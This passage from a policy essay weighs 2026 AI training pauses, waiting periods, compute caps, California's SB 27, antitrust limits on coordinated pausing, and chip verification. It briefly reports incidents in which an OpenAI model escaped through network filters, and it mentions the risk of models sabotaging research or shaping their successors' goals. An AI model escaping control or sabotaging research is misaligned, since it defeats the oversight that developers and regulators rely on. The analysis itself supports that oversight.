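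Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. But a six-week delay in pretraining need not delay a product by six weeks, because the company can use the same staff and computers to improve models it has already pretrained. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), asked whether this was a real pause or just part of Anthropic's normal cycle. Another commenter pointed out that Anthropic had also moved many researchers from improving capabilities to safety, which would be a sacrifice whatever the schedule. Dated training plans and records of computer use could help settle the question, but outsiders do not have them.

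Anthropic's decision to delay alone is surprising. In June, it had indicated that it would not, because a slowdown that was not worldwide would let the least cautious developers catch up. It may have changed its position because OpenAI's own troubles had already slowed OpenAI by a similar amount, so Anthropic would lose less ground by waiting. OpenAI did not announce a matching delay, but on the same day its *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down hurts them competitively.

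### Would the fixes have come anyway?

OpenAI and Anthropic both fixed faults during their pauses, but nobody can know what would have happened without the pauses. OpenAI would surely have closed the hole in its network filters either way. Stopping may have let engineers close it sooner, or prevented a second escape while they worked, but nobody can establish either from a single company's records. The September escape doesn't prove that the August pause failed, because there might have been several escapes without it.

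A period without accidents after a pause is also weak evidence that the pause worked, because serious accidents are rare. If escapes happen at random, once every two months on average, a company that fixed nothing would still have about a 61% chance of getting through the next month without one. Researchers would normally compare the company with a similar one that had not paused, but Anthropic, the obvious candidate in summer 2026, was dealing with similar accidents and had also paused some of its work.

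Most of the evidence also comes from the companies. They decide what to call a pause and when to reveal it, and both companies were reportedly preparing to go public at valuations of around a trillion dollars. Nolan observed that they seemed to be competing over which was more attuned to safety. Outside groups such as METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, and METR agreed to review Anthropic's. Outside reviews make the accounts of what went wrong more reliable, but they don't show how much the pauses helped.

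Companies rarely disclose that they considered a pause and rejected it, so no one can tell from the known cases how often a warning sign leads a developer to stop.

### Three pauses in biology

Biologists have paused dangerous research several times, and enough years have passed to see what rules followed.

| Pause | What stopped | When | Rules that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Some experiments that combined genes from different organisms | July 1974 to February 1975 | US research guidelines, 1976 |
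| H5N1 bird flu | Work that could make the virus spread more easily between mammals | January 2012 to January 2013 | US reviews of risky research, 2012, and of H5N1 funding, 2013 |
| Gain-of-function | New US funding for work that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | October 2014 to December 2017 | Special US review before funding, 2017 |

The first pause began after Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey tumour virus into bacteria that can live in the human gut. Other scientists feared that the bacteria could spread cancer. In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two types of experiment, those that would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance and those that would give them DNA from animal viruses. Other genetic research continued.

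About 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume the paused experiments. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead if laboratories matched their precautions to the danger, for example by using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They wanted to keep the most dangerous experiments on hold. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into guidelines for the researchers it funded. The NIH relaxed the guidelines within a few years, as the feared dangers did not appear.

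Berg later wrote that scientists everywhere had observed the moratorium, although this too is a participant's account. Competition strained the guidelines that followed. In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to copy the rat insulin gene, used a piece of bacterial DNA that NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the results and repeated the work with approved material. The public found out months later from the journal *Science*.

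The H5N1 pause came after two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, had made bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days to explain its benefits and give governments time to review their policies. They continued to study how easily natural strains spread. The pause lasted a year because governments needed longer. Journals published both teams' original results during the pause. Researchers in countries with suitable rules resumed in January 2013, while those with American funding had to wait for the US government to finish writing its rules.

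The third pause covered gain-of-function research, in which scientists give an organism new or stronger abilities. The US government imposed it after a series of laboratory accidents in 2014. Workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had potentially exposed dozens of colleagues to anthrax and had sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and someone had found forgotten vials of smallpox at NIH. None of these accidents came from gain-of-function research, but they weakened confidence that laboratories could contain what they made. Officials asked researchers without government funding to stop voluntarily.

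Francis Collins, then director of NIH, told *The New York Times* in 2017 that the pause had halted 21 projects and that the agency had later exempted 10 of them. During the pause, the government commissioned a long study of risks and benefits and consulted expert advisers. The resulting rules required a special review before the US health department would fund work expected to create a more dangerous potential pandemic virus. In 2023, the government's advisers recommended that the review cover more research. In May 2025, President Trump ordered funding suspended again while officials wrote stricter rules.

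### How far does AI resemble biology?

Only a handful of companies can train a frontier AI model, whereas any well-equipped molecular biology laboratory was soon able to do recombinant DNA experiments. But Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers, so a pause limited to the United States would be useful only briefly unless Chinese developers joined.

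A larger difference is financial. In 1974, most of the affected biologists worked at universities, and there was hardly any genetic engineering industry. Waiting could mean missing a discovery, but it did not threaten an employer's existence. NIH could also withhold grants from anyone who ignored its guidelines. Frontier developers get their money from investors and customers, so a government cannot stop them by withholding grants.

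Detection is harder to compare. A biologist could do a forbidden experiment in an ordinary laboratory without anyone outside noticing. But academic scientists build careers by publishing, so they would gain little from a result they had to hide. An AI company can profit from a secret advance by using it in a product or in its own research. Large training runs need enormous data centres, which are hard to hide, but an outside observer cannot easily tell whether the computers are training a new model or serving customers. Partial pauses are even harder to check. Anthropic shut down some of its training environments for weeks before outsiders learned of it.

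The biology pauses also gave someone other than the researchers a say in when work could resume. NIH funded the research, so it was not fully independent, but it could impose conditions that laboratories disagreed with. OpenAI and Anthropic set the conditions for ending their own training pauses and decided for themselves when they had met them.

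## How much time would a compulsory slowdown buy?

Anthropic chose how long to delay its own next model, but in the same November essay Amodei proposed a delay that the law would impose on every frontier company. He wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. He does not want to ban all use of AI in AI research, because companies have for years used models for mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data.

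As a compromise, Dario Amodei proposes a waiting period (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). After training a model with "significantly greater capabilities", a company would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could later lengthen the wait substantially. The company could still use the new model for safety research immediately. Anthropic's own experimental version lasts 14 days.

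### Why the delay is not simply the length of the wait

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that such a rule would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, by 126 days if the wait were 60 days and by 37 days if it were 14. Each wait slows a company's research only slightly because the work continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

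To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a new model makes research three times as fast as it would be without AI, and its predecessor makes it twice as fast. During a 60-day wait, the company uses the predecessor and does the equivalent of 120 days of unaided research. With the new model, the same work would have taken 40 days, so the company has lost 20 days. If this happens for six generations in a row, the total loss is 120 days.

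That total is close to Gould and Bostock's only by coincidence. If the new model made research ten times as fast and its predecessor only doubled the speed, the same 60-day wait would set the company back 48 days. A waiting period therefore slows a company little while each model is slightly better than the last, and much more once models improve in leaps. Amodei calls it a "control rod", after the rods that keep a nuclear reaction under control.

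Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, estimated the delay to two earlier milestones. The first is AI that matches the best human AI researchers and so fully automates AI research. The second is AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. The last column of the table gives Gould and Bostock's figures.

| Wait | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
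|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

Lifland also estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, but suspects that the true figure is slightly higher. The delay happens only once, whereas a waiting period would apply to every new model.

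### What the estimates assume

All of these figures come from the AI Futures Project's model of takeoff, the period in which AI research speeds up because AI is doing more of it. In the model, compute grows by about 180% a year however fast AI improves, and AI gets steadily better at judging which experiments are worth running. The group recently brought its forecasts forward because METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR would not have been surprised by any speed from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's guess that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

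Lifland's figures are also medians from wide ranges. He assumed, generously by his own account, that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Amodei's version applies only to significantly more capable models, so a company could perhaps avoid the wait entirely by introducing a series of models, each only slightly better than the last.

The model may also overestimate how quickly AI learns research judgement. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, separates two skills that the model treats alike. The first is predicting whether a result from a small experiment will hold up in a large one, which a company can check and train for. The second is telling whether a better test score means a more useful AI system, which is much harder to check. If AI acquires the second skill at a sixth of the assumed speed, the date for automating white-collar work moves back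 20 months, from June 2027 to February 2029. That is about five times the delay the 60-day wait would cause.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) questions the 80% figure. A company has good reason to give faster researchers more compute for experiments, and some of the acceleration comes from that compute. Tadepalli calculates that AI itself accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

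If that is right, each wait may cause less delay. Suppose the new model speeds up research by only 50% and its predecessor by 25%. A 60-day wait then delays research by 10 days, half as much as in the first illustration. But takeoff would also be slower, leaving time for more generations and more waits, so the total delay could be shorter or longer.

### Limits on compute

A waiting period restricts which models a company may use for research. In August, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) had already proposed four other ways to slow AI down. The simplest is a temporary stop to all work that makes frontier models more capable, including models that stay in-house. A government could enforce it by making companies spend all their compute on serving customers. This would halt both training and experiments, but people could still think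 up better algorithms. A company could also appear to comply by renting chips through another firm or recording its experiments as customer traffic. The group regards a full stop as a stopgap until better rules are ready.

Under the second option, a company would have to spend at least, say, 70% of its compute on customers and 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors would check that the company had published all the code and results from its safety research, with few exceptions, and would not have to decide whether a project was really about safety. A company that disguised capability research as safety research would therefore be giving that research to its rivals. It might do better to cheat on the customer share, for example by counting a friendly start-up as a customer and then using what the start-up learned.

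Two members of the group, Larsen and Dean, later turned this into a simpler cap on compute for capability research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) estimates that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay takeoff by about a year. In its example, a company starts out using 64% of its compute for capability research and 19% to serve customers.

A cap like this would slow research immediately. Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If labour stays the same and research compute falls from 64% to 15% of total compute, the rate of progress roughly halves. The real drop would be larger, because the cap also limits the AI agents that do some of the labour.

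The effect wears off, however, if the cap stays at 15% while the company keeps adding chips. At the 180% yearly growth assumed in the takeoff model, 15% of the company's compute after about 17 months would be as much as 64% was at the start. Waiting periods, by contrast, matter more as AI improves faster. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) therefore favor combining the two if politics allows it.

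Checking compliance with a cap requires knowing what the chips are used for. On a website with the same title as their article, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every job, classify it as capability research or not, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the totals. Any work that makes models even slightly more capable would count as capability research, even if it also improves safety. Dean and Larsen worry most about cheating by using compute outside the company or misclassifying jobs, because staff could do either without lying outright. They expect an error of about 6% even with much stronger auditing.

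Enforcing a waiting period requires the same records. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company can use unmonitored compute to break almost any rule about its research. It could keep its new model out of the research systems an auditor sees and run it elsewhere.

### Longer waits and limits on risk

The August proposal's third option would make companies wait perhaps nine months after a model finishes training before using it for AI research. This would slow takeoff much more than a 60-day wait would. It would also delay the point at which a model is clever enough to sabotage the research it is helping with, or to shape its successor to share its own goals. A company could still evade the rule by labelling capability work as safety work, or by selling the new model to customers and then training on their conversations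 with it.

The fourth option limits risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company's work, and the company would have to stay below a limit such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month. Companies could go faster when they had good evidence of safety, or gain more freedom by choosing safer but less efficient methods. But a limit of 1% a month would still allow a lot of risk. A company at the limit for a year would have an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe. If five companies were at the limit and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 26% after six months and 45% after a year.

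Lifland and colleagues considered the risk limit their best guess at an ideal system, though it would take longer to prepare. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, their colleague Westover (2026) argues against relying on such assessments today because nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Assessors would have to rely on disputed judgements while under heavy pressure to let work continue. A company could then comply on paper and get official approval for a dangerous model without hiding anything.

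A fifth design is mainly meant to make time for testing. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that developers regularly save copies of a model during training and file a hash of each one, a short fingerprint calculated from the exact weights, with an auditor. For a set number of days after filing, the company could use that copy only for safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one named copy, for instance to counter a model that was already causing damage.

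This proposal closes one of the gaps in Amodei's by comparing each new model with the last one that completed its wait, so a company could not avoid the wait by making many small improvements. The hash lets an auditor check that the company is using the model it filed, but not whether it is running another model elsewhere. A company could also file the hash, run a few easy tests and do nothing more until the wait ended.

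In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) would instead require 90 days of public use before a model may help build its successor. He argues that a company that does not trust its model with the public should not trust it to create a more powerful one. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton proposes a similar rule without the fixed wait. Both fear that companies will otherwise keep their best models to themselves.

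Public use would reveal faults that testers had missed. But Patel's argument is stronger for models that might pursue their own goals than for models that people might misuse. A company can vet the employees who use a model in-house, but not millions of strangers, some of whom might want help with a biological weapon. Patel answers that monitoring too weak to catch such a user would also miss a rogue model inside the company. A company could also technically satisfy his rule by releasing the model at a price that almost nobody would pay.

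### California's bill

California may be the first to try some of these ideas. In December 2026, State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which combines a compute cap with a waiting period from April 1, 2027. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who have advised one of its co-sponsors, support the bill in *Analyzing SB 27* but list many ways around it.

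The cap and the waiting period would both apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The cap would limit the share of their compute they could use for frontier research, including training, experiments and AI agents. The waiting period would start from a developer's last change to a model's weights. During this period, the developer could train and test the model, sell access to it, and use it for safety and security. The developer could not use the model to automate frontier research, or use its output to make major improvements to training methods.

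The bill does not yet give a percentage for the cap or a length for the wait, so nobody can calculate how much time it would buy. Lifland and colleagues say it might buy about a year, but call that estimate quite optimistic. They worry that the limits will be too weak and may come too late. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, thinks AI is as likely as not to match the best human AI researchers by May 2027, a month after the rules would start.

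The biggest loophole is an exemption for models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. Algorithms improve so quickly that a new model below this limit may be better than a larger one from several months earlier. A company could therefore obey the waiting period for larger models and use the new small model for its research. Start-ups could also do research with a large developer's newest model without waiting or using up the developer's compute allowance, and the results might reach the developer.

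Developers would have to report how they use their compute, but independent checks of those reports would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap, and the regulator would have no power to audit them before then. The maximum fine per violation per day is $1 million or an unspecified percentage of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater. A million dollars a day is little to a company that could win the race by cheating, so whether the fine deters cheating depends largely on the unspecified percentage.

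A federal law could also override California's. Amodei says any federal bill should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas, according to Mowshowitz, who agrees.

### Would AI catch up afterwards?

Critics of pauses often warn of an overhang, a build-up of unused chips and ideas that developers could use all at once when the pause ends. If compute grew by 180% during a one-year pause, the first training run afterwards could use 2.8 times as much compute as before, along with a year of algorithmic improvements. Leicht (2026) writes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that it would be a blunder to stop and then resume in a worse position.

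Even with an overhang, a company barred from training a model for a year will usually reach a given level of capability later than it otherwise would have. The danger is that it will get there in one large step. Researchers would then miss the chance to study the intermediate models, in which they might have found faults while those faults were less dangerous.

The risk of overhang is greatest after a full stop, because companies could keep collecting chips. A compute cap has a similar problem if the government lifts it suddenly, since a company could go from spending 15% of its compute on research to 64% in a day. Raising the cap slowly would avoid this. A waiting period causes the least overhang because companies keep training models, which is one reason annawang would not block training during the wait.

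wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, predicts the opposite of an overhang. AI progress depends on investors' enthusiasm, and a pause could end it and leave the field in a long slump. The world might then never get superintelligence, which wolajacy considers worse than a moderate risk of extinction. The two objections cannot both apply in full, because chips will not pile up if investors stop paying for them. The second also applies much less to a compute cap than to a full stop, because the company would have more compute with which to earn money. In Larsen and Dean's example, the customers' share rises from 19% to 51%.

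Any real delay would still postpone benefits. If more capable AI would lead to new medicines, some people will die waiting for them. A four-month delay is worthwhile if it substantially reduces the risk of a catastrophe, but not if the company merely waits. A slowdown in one country would also give rivals abroad time to catch up, although *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the United States can tolerate this because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China.

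A compulsory slowdown would also burden some companies more than others. A company with hundreds of millions of users can easily use 70% of its compute to serve them, but a research start-up without a product cannot. SB 27 reduces this unfairness by exempting small developers. But it lets each developer choose how to measure its compute, and a company with many kinds of chips has more ways to make the share it uses for research look small.

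### What could safety researchers do with the time?

A 60-day wait would be long enough for some useful tests. annawang mentions problems that short tests tend to miss, such as those that appear when many copies of a model work together, or when one works on a long task and remembers what it has done. A company could also repair its security before the new model gets wide access to its systems. Amodei's proposal exempts safety work, so the company could use its best model for that work during the 60 days while capability researchers used an older one. The 126-day figure does not include this advantage.

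The extra time is more useful if companies also put more resources into safety. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) modelled a company that moves compute from serving customers to safety research, mostly early on. This reduced the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger was smaller, without delaying any capability. Taking compute from capability research as well reduced the probability by at most one more percentage point.

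Delay may still be useful. Gan's model limits how long any capability may be delayed, and in his earlier model of three labs, a much longer slowdown reduced the risk far more. Both results depend on his assumption that safety research reliably makes later models safer. If the main obstacle is that nobody knows which research to do, extra compute will help less, and people may need time to think.

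Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei's proposals would not gain the extra year or two he hopes for. Lifland thinks that even two years would be too few, and that making the risk very small would take many years and probably an international agreement. Larsen and Dean would therefore use the year gained from their compute cap to negotiate a more lasting slowdown as well as to do research.

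## Could rival developers agree on a pause and check that it is kept?

Compute caps and waiting periods need a law, and a company that slows down alone may only help its rivals. Developers could instead agree among themselves when to stop. In June 2026, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) sets out Anthropic's conditions: several well-resourced developers in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, and they would need to settle what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides.

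### The Coordinated Pausing scheme

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, had proposed answers to those questions in 2023. Their pause starts when a model fails a test, so nobody has to stop until someone finds a danger. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outsiders test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to develop biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, does not release it, and does the same with similar models. The developer also restricts access to similar models already in use and stops publishing related research.
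3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards, preferably with an outsider overseeing the investigation.
5. Work resumes when the model meets a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the test it failed.

Alaga and Schuett don't define what counts as failing or which models are similar, and both definitions matter a great deal. If "similar" were defined broadly, the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos might have stopped work at OpenAI and Google too, whereas a narrow definition would have stopped only Mythos.

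The scheme has four versions. The table's last column gives Felstead's view of the risk under US antitrust law, which protects competition between companies.

| Version | What it relies on | Who checks | Who decides when to resume | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure after developers publish test results | Nobody, though whistleblowers may speak up | Each developer | Little |
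| Pausing agreement | A contract between developers, with penalties | The developers | The developers together | Considerable |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer's own contract with the same auditor | The auditor | The auditor | Smaller, but still present |
| Legal duty | A law, with fines | A regulator | The regulator, advised by the auditor | None |

Voluntary pausing is the easiest to start, but a developer that runs its own tests can run them so that its models pass. A contract is more binding, although a company might decide that breaking it is worth the penalty. Alaga and Schuett would eventually like a legal duty to pause. Until then, they think a mutual auditor best balances what would help against what developers might accept. Developers would still have to trust one organisation with decisions that could cost them billions of dollars.

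### Why the agreement might be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. But they usually condemn agreements to fix prices or limit output *per se*, meaning without hearing any justification. A joint pause looks like an agreement to limit output, because competitors promise each other to stop developing and releasing products.

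Felstead points out that whatever makes a pause credible also makes it easier to challenge in court. Promises, duties to notify rivals, inspections and penalties all help to prove that an agreement exists. Alaga and Schuett, who say they are not antitrust experts, expected separate contracts with a third party to avoid the problem. Felstead finds that arrangement more defensible than a direct agreement, but one company would still have to restrict its output because another failed a test.

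Developers might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason. The Supreme Court applied it in a 1984 case about college football, because teams cannot sell games unless they agree on some rules. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) suggests that an independent auditor using objective tests would help developers argue for similar treatment.

Developers that agreed to a pause could still lose an antitrust case. In 1978, an engineers' association told the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would endanger the public by lowering the quality of engineering. The Court rejected this defence as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Developers would have to argue something similar, that competition in AI is too dangerous. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to them because an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people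 who had bought nothing from the companies. But a company's lawyers would have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the plaintiffs' losses.

A developer that pauses on its own initiative does not have this problem, and neither does a rival that independently decides to follow. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model restrain each other in this way, by watching and responding. Discussing a pause with rivals is riskier, and Alaga and Schuett warn that even communication between developers about their plans to pause could violate European Union law.

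OpenAI's charter may raise the same difficulty. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, and to start assisting it. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it could hardly assist a rival without the rival's agreement.

### Legal ways out

The simplest solution is a law that requires developers to stop when a model crosses a specified threshold. Companies that obey such a law are not conspiring, so the antitrust problem largely disappears. The US government has already delayed individual models without such a law. Besides making Anthropic suspend access to Fable in June 2026, it asked OpenAI to postpone the broad release of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). But each decision covered a single product and gave developers no rule for a joint pause.

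Congress could instead exempt safety agreements from antitrust law, as Amodei asked in September. AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, but the administration dismissed the request as an attempt to protect their market position, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), had already said that, in his personal opinion, "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want an exemption and new regulations at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

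Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, quotes David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, telling the companies to stop seeking a waiver "so you can form a cartel". If they did not want superintelligence, he wrote, they could simply agree not to build it. If he meant that they should agree with each other, that is poor legal advice, because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could sue even if the federal government chose not to.

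Official guidance would be a smaller step. The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors at the end of the Biden administration and did not replace them. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) complained about this in its response to the agencies' joint inquiry into new guidelines. The venture capital firm a16z (2026) asked the agencies to protect joint work on AI evaluations and the sharing of information about misuse, but to remain highly suspicious when competitors share plans for future output and innovation. A pause agreement consists largely of such plans, so this kind of guidance would protect joint testing but leave the pause open to antitrust challenge.

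Developers could also work through a standards body. US law requires courts to judge the development of standards by the rule of reason, and Felstead asks whether a mutual auditor could qualify for this treatment. A standards body could define what counts as failing a test, and each developer could then decide for itself whether to stop. This would be legally safer but would give each company less assurance that its rivals would stop too.

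Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without an exemption. They used only models that were already public, and Lawfare suggests this may have been because they feared that sharing unreleased ones would draw regulators' attention.

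### Finding the chips

An inspector checking a pause has to find the chips that could train a frontier model and then determine what they are being used for. Large training runs are hard to hide. An H100, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia, can perform roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. A run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 29,000 H100s running for 100 days. With their servers and cooling, the chips would draw around 40 megawatts.

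Few companies make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could compare sales records with the chips they count in data centres. Inspectors would miss smuggled chips, and might miss those sold before anyone kept proper records. Satellite images and building permits can reveal the data centres. The research group Epoch AI uses both to track large sites, estimating their power from visible equipment such as cooling units. A company could still hide a smaller site inside an ordinary industrial building.

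Electricity use shows whether a data centre is busy, but it shows less reliably whether the centre is training a model or serving customers. Training often makes the power draw of thousands of chips rise and fall together, but an operator could disguise this pattern by running other jobs at the same time.

### Finding out what the chips are doing

Inspectors therefore need access to the data centre or its records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check how a country uses thousands of advanced chips. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. If a country defeated one method, another might still detect the violation. Baker and colleagues think countries could eventually verify an agreement like this,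 but engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of the devices.

Training records can reveal more than power use can. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that developers save copies of a model's weights at intervals during training. An inspector can choose two consecutive copies, repeat the training between them and check whether the result matches the later copy. This can expose a false account of a declared run, but to rule out undeclared runs, inspectors must also account for nearly all of the developer's chips.

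At a company with a million H100s, even the 6% error that Dean and Larsen expect would amount to 60,000 chips, enough to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about seven weeks.

Inspectors also need to know that the model they tested is the one in use. OpenAI's outside testers examined a different version of GPT-4 from the one the company released. Alaga and Schuett suggest giving both versions the same secret questions and comparing their answers, or having the company that supplies the computers check a hash of the weights. Developers often update models after release, so inspectors would need to repeat the check.

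Employees know things that no sensor can detect, such as whether a "safety" project is really meant to make a model more capable. Evaluators embedded in the company, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, can question employees about such projects or about chips missing from the records. But a company could limit a secret project to a few loyal people, and as AI agents do more of the research, the project needs fewer people who might report it.

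### Smaller and scattered training runs

Checking a pause becomes harder when a dangerous model needs less compute. A training run of 10²⁴ operations would need only about 290 H100s for 100 days. They would draw about 0.4 megawatts, which a medium-sized building could supply without attracting attention.

A draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), therefore sets very low limits. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, far below the current frontier. It would also monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. Sixteen of these chips would need about five years to reach the training limit.

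However, 18 clusters of that size could reach it in 100 days if their owner linked them without losing much speed. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), by Prime Intellect, describes reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter model using computers scattered around the world. This stage of training is relatively easy to spread out, because many computers can attempt tasks separately and send back the results. Prime Intellect started from a model that someone else had trained, so it did not show that a secret group could build a frontier model from nothing. But if a pause allowed people to keep existing models, a secret group would have many to start from.

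Better algorithms would also weaken a fixed limit, as they would weaken the one in California's bill. If they cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third every year, a model that takes 29,000 chips today would take about 360 in four years. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. This ban would be much harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because some of the research needs almost no equipment. Scher and colleagues think their treaty would have been technically sufficient when they wrote it, but admit that governments lacked the will to adopt it.

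### Would a slowdown hand China the lead?

Opponents of a US slowdown say that China would carry on and overtake the US. In August 2026, Sacks argued that a US agency to approve AI models would handicap American companies because China would not adopt the same constraints (Fortune, 2026). Trump took a similar view in September when he rejected the chief executives' call for a slowdown and told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*).

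This is an objection to slowing down unilaterally. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points out that most people who discuss a full pause want a mutual one. The campaign group Pause AI, for example, asks for a treaty that China would also have to sign. The objection still applies if China refuses to sign or secretly breaks the treaty, which is one reason verification matters.

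The United States may also have some time to spare. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient. Because the estimate compares two sites, it is a better guide to the largest training run each country could do in one place than to their total compute.

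How long the gap lasts depends partly on US policy. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the most important controllable factor in whether China catches up. Anthropic has also urged democracies not to waste their lead in compute. The company would gain commercially from export controls because it competes with Chinese developers, but Epoch AI's figures support its view that a lack of chips seriously constrains those developers.

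A US slowdown would also slow companies that depend on copying American models, because there would be less new work to copy. These companies can train their own models on an American model's answers, use its published methods or steal its weights. Alaga and Schuett's scheme would reduce copying further by stopping the publication of related research. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have reportedly joined forces against copying, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, so these rivals were evidently willing to cooperate when it protected their business.

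Suppose that a Chinese developer is nine months behind American companies when they pause for a year. If it can progress independently as fast as the American companies did, it will be three months ahead when the pause ends. If it can only copy their work, it will catch up after nine months, have nothing more to copy until they resume, and then fall behind again. Chinese developers probably do some of both, so a short pause would reduce the American lead but need not eliminate it, while a long pause would be much riskier.

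Alaga and Schuett thought the worry that China would catch up during a pause was overblown. They expected pauses to be too short for it to catch up meaningfully and export controls to hold it back. They also thought fear of the Communist Party would discourage Chinese companies from building frontier language models, a prediction that looks wrong now that Alibaba and DeepSeek are major developers. Amodei still calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He would also keep export controls in place.

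### Would a joint pause protect the leaders?

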